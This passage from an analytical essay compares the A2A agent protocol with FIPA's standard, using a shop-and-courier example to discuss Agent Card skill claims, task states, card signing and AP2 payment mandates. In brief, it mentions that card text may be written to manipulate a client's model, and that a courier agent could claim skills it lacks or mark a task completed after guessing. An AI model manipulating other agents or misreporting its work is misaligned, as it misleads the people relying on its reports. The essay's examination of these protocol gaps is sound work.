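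The claim about same-day delivery is different. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data definitions, describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept" covering things the agent is likely to succeed at. In a second guide, *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) notes that the protocol has no semantics for skills, so a developer has to match tasks to agents with a language model or a hand-made table. He also compares the example requests on a card to product copy, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. At least until a customer complains, a courier can list a skill it doesn't have without penalty and may win jobs with it, which makes the claim cheap talk in the economists' sense.

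The gain from a false Agent Card probably depends on the model that reads it, as the gain from false advertising did in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market. Businesses in that market advertised through its own listings, not Agent Cards, but a card's text also goes into the client's model.

### A2A beside FIPA's standard

| | FIPA | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Message types | 22 communicative acts | None; a role shows only which side sent the message |
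| Meaning | A logical formula for each act | Short English definitions of the states; the content is up to the agents |
| Order | A separate protocol for each kind of exchange, such as the contract net | One task lifecycle for everything |
| Deadlines | The `reply-by` field | No standard field |
| Endings | A closing message, such as *refuse* or *failure* | A terminal state, which the server sets |
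| Sincerity | The sender must believe what it informs others of | No condition |

A2A keeps some of FIPA's acts in another form. An A2A server rejects a task where a FIPA agent would send *refuse*, and marks a task as failed where a FIPA agent would send *failure*. A client cancels a task through a dedicated operation, and error codes cover some of the cases for which FIPA uses *not-understood*.

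FIPA's *agree* has no counterpart. "Submitted" means only that the server has acknowledged the task, and the server may still reject it later if it decides that it can't or won't continue. The protocol therefore allows a courier to accept the crate at noon, find better-paid work at two and reject the task. FIPA's request protocol would have required the courier to report a failure, and Singh would have counted this as a broken commitment.

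A2A also has nothing like *propose* or *accept-proposal*. A shop that wants bids from five couriers can open a task with each and ask for a price in prose. If a courier returns its price as an artifact and completes the task, the shop has to award the job in a new task. The new message can refer to the earlier task by its identifier, but A2A doesn't require the two prices to match, because it treats them as text. BSPL's rule on repeated parameters would have ruled out a mismatch.

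A2A differs most from the theory of joint intentions in how a task ends. In that theory, a delivery isn't over until the shop agrees that the crate has arrived, but A2A gives the client no way to dispute a completed task. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, written before version 1.0, explains that a task in a terminal state can't restart and that any follow-up becomes a new task. This keeps the bookkeeping simple, because each artifact belongs to one finished task and clients can refer to it knowing that it won't change. But if the crate isn't at dock 3, the shop has to open a second task to complain, and the first remains "completed". A marketplace that released payment when a task reached that state would let the courier decide when it gets paid.

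Dropping the sincerity condition matters less than it might seem to, because nobody could check whether agents met it. Without it, A2A has solved the conformance problem, in the sense that developers can now test whether an agent follows the standard. Ghumare lists tools for this, including the A2A Inspector, which shows an agent's raw messages next to a validation report. These tests are possible because the standard requires nothing about agents' beliefs, so an agent that lies in every message can pass them.

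The loss of message types matters more, because it makes public commitments harder to identify. A FIPA *agree* is recognisable as an acceptance, whereas a courier on A2A might write "we should be able to get it there by five". The shop may read this as a promise, and the courier may later call it an estimate. The two firms could use a language model to choose between the readings, but they might use different models and get different answers.

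### What a signature proves

A server may sign its Agent Card. The specification sets out the steps exactly:

1. The courier's software converts the card to a standard form. It removes the signature field, most default values and any unnecessary spacing, and sorts the remaining fields by name.
2. It computes a signature from this text with a private key and adds the signature to the card, along with the key's identifier.
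3. The shop's software converts the card it has received to the same standard form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anybody has changed the content, the check fails.

A successful check shows that whoever holds the private key signed this exact card. Without the check, someone could copy a trusted courier's card and change only the address, and the shop would send its jobs to an impostor. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, the card is the client's only source of truth about a remote agent. But signing and checking are both optional in AG2, as they are in the standard.

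The shop also has to know whose key it is. The signature may give a web address for the public key, and an impostor could put its own address there, so the check means little unless the shop has an independent reason to connect the key with the courier. Ghumare likewise writes that signing protects the integrity of the card, but the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

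None of this shows whether the courier can deliver on the same day. A card with a valid signature can still contain false claims, or text that its owner wrote to manipulate the client's model.

A signature on a false claim can still be useful because it makes the claim hard to deny later. If the shop keeps the signed card, it can show a court or a marketplace that the courier advertised same-day delivery. This is the sort of public record that Singh's commitments need. However, the specification doesn't require a date on the card or in the signature, so the courier could say that it had withdrawn the card before the shop placed its order. A2A also has no standard signature for messages, task states or artifacts. The connection is encrypted, and the shop can verify the courier's server while connected, but the shop's log of the conversation doesn't prove to anyone else what the courier sent,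 so the courier could deny having reported the crate as delivered.

### Signed payment mandates

Payments need stronger evidence, because a bank has to know whether a customer approved a purchase that an agent made. Ghumare notes that A2A leaves payment to a separate protocol that runs alongside it. Google published this protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. AP2 mainly uses mandates, which are signed records of what somebody has authorised.

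In that first version, an *intent mandate* records what the customer has told the agent to buy and within what limits. A *cart mandate* records the customer's approval of particular goods at a particular price, which the merchant has also signed. A third mandate shows the payment network that an agent was involved.

Suppose a buyer signs an authorisation for its agent to spend up to €4,000 on a van, and the agent agrees to pay €4,600. The seller can't present this as an approved purchase, because the signed limit is lower. If the buyer instead signs a cart for €4,000, it can't later claim that its agent acted without approval, and the seller can't charge €4,300 without contradicting the signed price.

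Here the signatures show who made a statement and can also make it true. When an agent says "my owner has approved this purchase", the owner's signature settles whether that is true, because signing is how the owner gives approval. Austin's performatives work in the same way. But a seller can't make a faulty gearbox sound by signing a statement that it is. The mandates therefore protect the buyer against false claims about what it authorised and against changes to the price, but not against a faulty van.

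They could help indirectly if the signed cart described the van's condition. The buyer could then prove what the seller had claimed, and a mechanic could establish whether it was true. It would still be hard to prove that the seller knew about the fault.

### Should the meaning be in the protocol?

A2A's designers had practical reasons to leave the meaning of messages to the agents. One of their guiding principles is opaque execution, which means that agents work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools. Firms are more likely to connect their agents if they can keep these private, and a rule about what an agent believes would make little sense when nobody may look inside it. The designers also wanted a simple protocol based on existing web standards, which most programmers already know.

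History partly supports them. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, observe that KQML and FIPA's language depended on formal vocabularies that developers had to write by hand, which made the languages hard to scale and awkward to combine with web services. Language models remove much of that work. A shop can write "leave it with Marta if nobody is at the dock", and the courier's agent will probably understand without a formal vocabulary that covers the instruction.

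But in the same survey, Yuan and colleagues also compared 18 protocols on three layers: whether messages arrive, whether they have a shared format, and whether both agents understand them in the same way. They found mature support for the first two and little for the third, which includes ways to clarify a request or verify that an action did what the sender meant. Developers then have to handle these matters in prompts and application-specific code, which creates hidden work when they connect to anyone else. In the survey's example, an agent is told to "Book a flight to Springfield", and current protocols have no built-in way to settle whether that means Springfield, Illinois, or Springfield, Massachusetts.

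This is slightly unfair to A2A, whose "input required" state gives the server a proper way to ask. But A2A has no rule on when the server must ask. A courier that isn't sure which of the shop's two sites has the right dock 3 may ask, guess, or pick the nearer one and mark the task as completed. FIPA's standard wouldn't have prevented this either. A survey of designs can't show how often such misunderstandings happen in practice.

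*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) examines governance, another kind of content that the protocols can't express. It counts four official example extensions to A2A, for things such as timestamps and tracing, and finds that none of them addresses governance. The paper also describes IBM's Agent Communication Protocol as having typed messages such as *propose*, *accept* and *reject*, in the tradition of FIPA. Ghumare reports that IBM's protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, so A2A could have adopted these types if this description is right. Version 1.0 of A2A has no such types. However, the governance paper's history isn't entirely reliable, as it dates Google's donation of A2A to the Linux Foundation to 2026, a year late.

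Other researchers want to replace or supplement A2A. *LDP* (2026) proposes a protocol that gives more weight to each agent's identity, and rates it above A2A and MCP in a comparison of features. The comparison deserves some caution because it treats A2A communication as stateless, although A2A's tasks keep their state between messages. Better identity information would make it easier to give agents a reputation, but it wouldn't reveal whether a particular message was true. A designer who wanted to check the structure of an exchange could in principle put a BSPL protocol on top of A2A and send its messages as structured data.

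A2A's extensions allow a more modest repair by letting agents add agreed fields to their messages and artifacts. A server can refuse to work with clients that don't support an extension. In one example from the specification, a citation extension, an agent that reports a rise in global temperatures attaches the title and address of its source and the passage it relied on. The reader can then check whether the source supports the claim. This gives agents somewhere to put the evidence that Singh's entitlement commitment calls for, but an agent could still choose its sources selectively or cite a worthless one.

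A delivery extension could do something similar for the courier. It might define fields for the price, the deadline and a receipt signed by the dock, and state that a server that accepts the task commits to those terms. The agents could discuss everything else in prose. AP2 already handles payments this way, with exact terms for the sum and the approval. The shops and couriers would first have to agree on the fields, though, and KQML's users never agreed on theirs.
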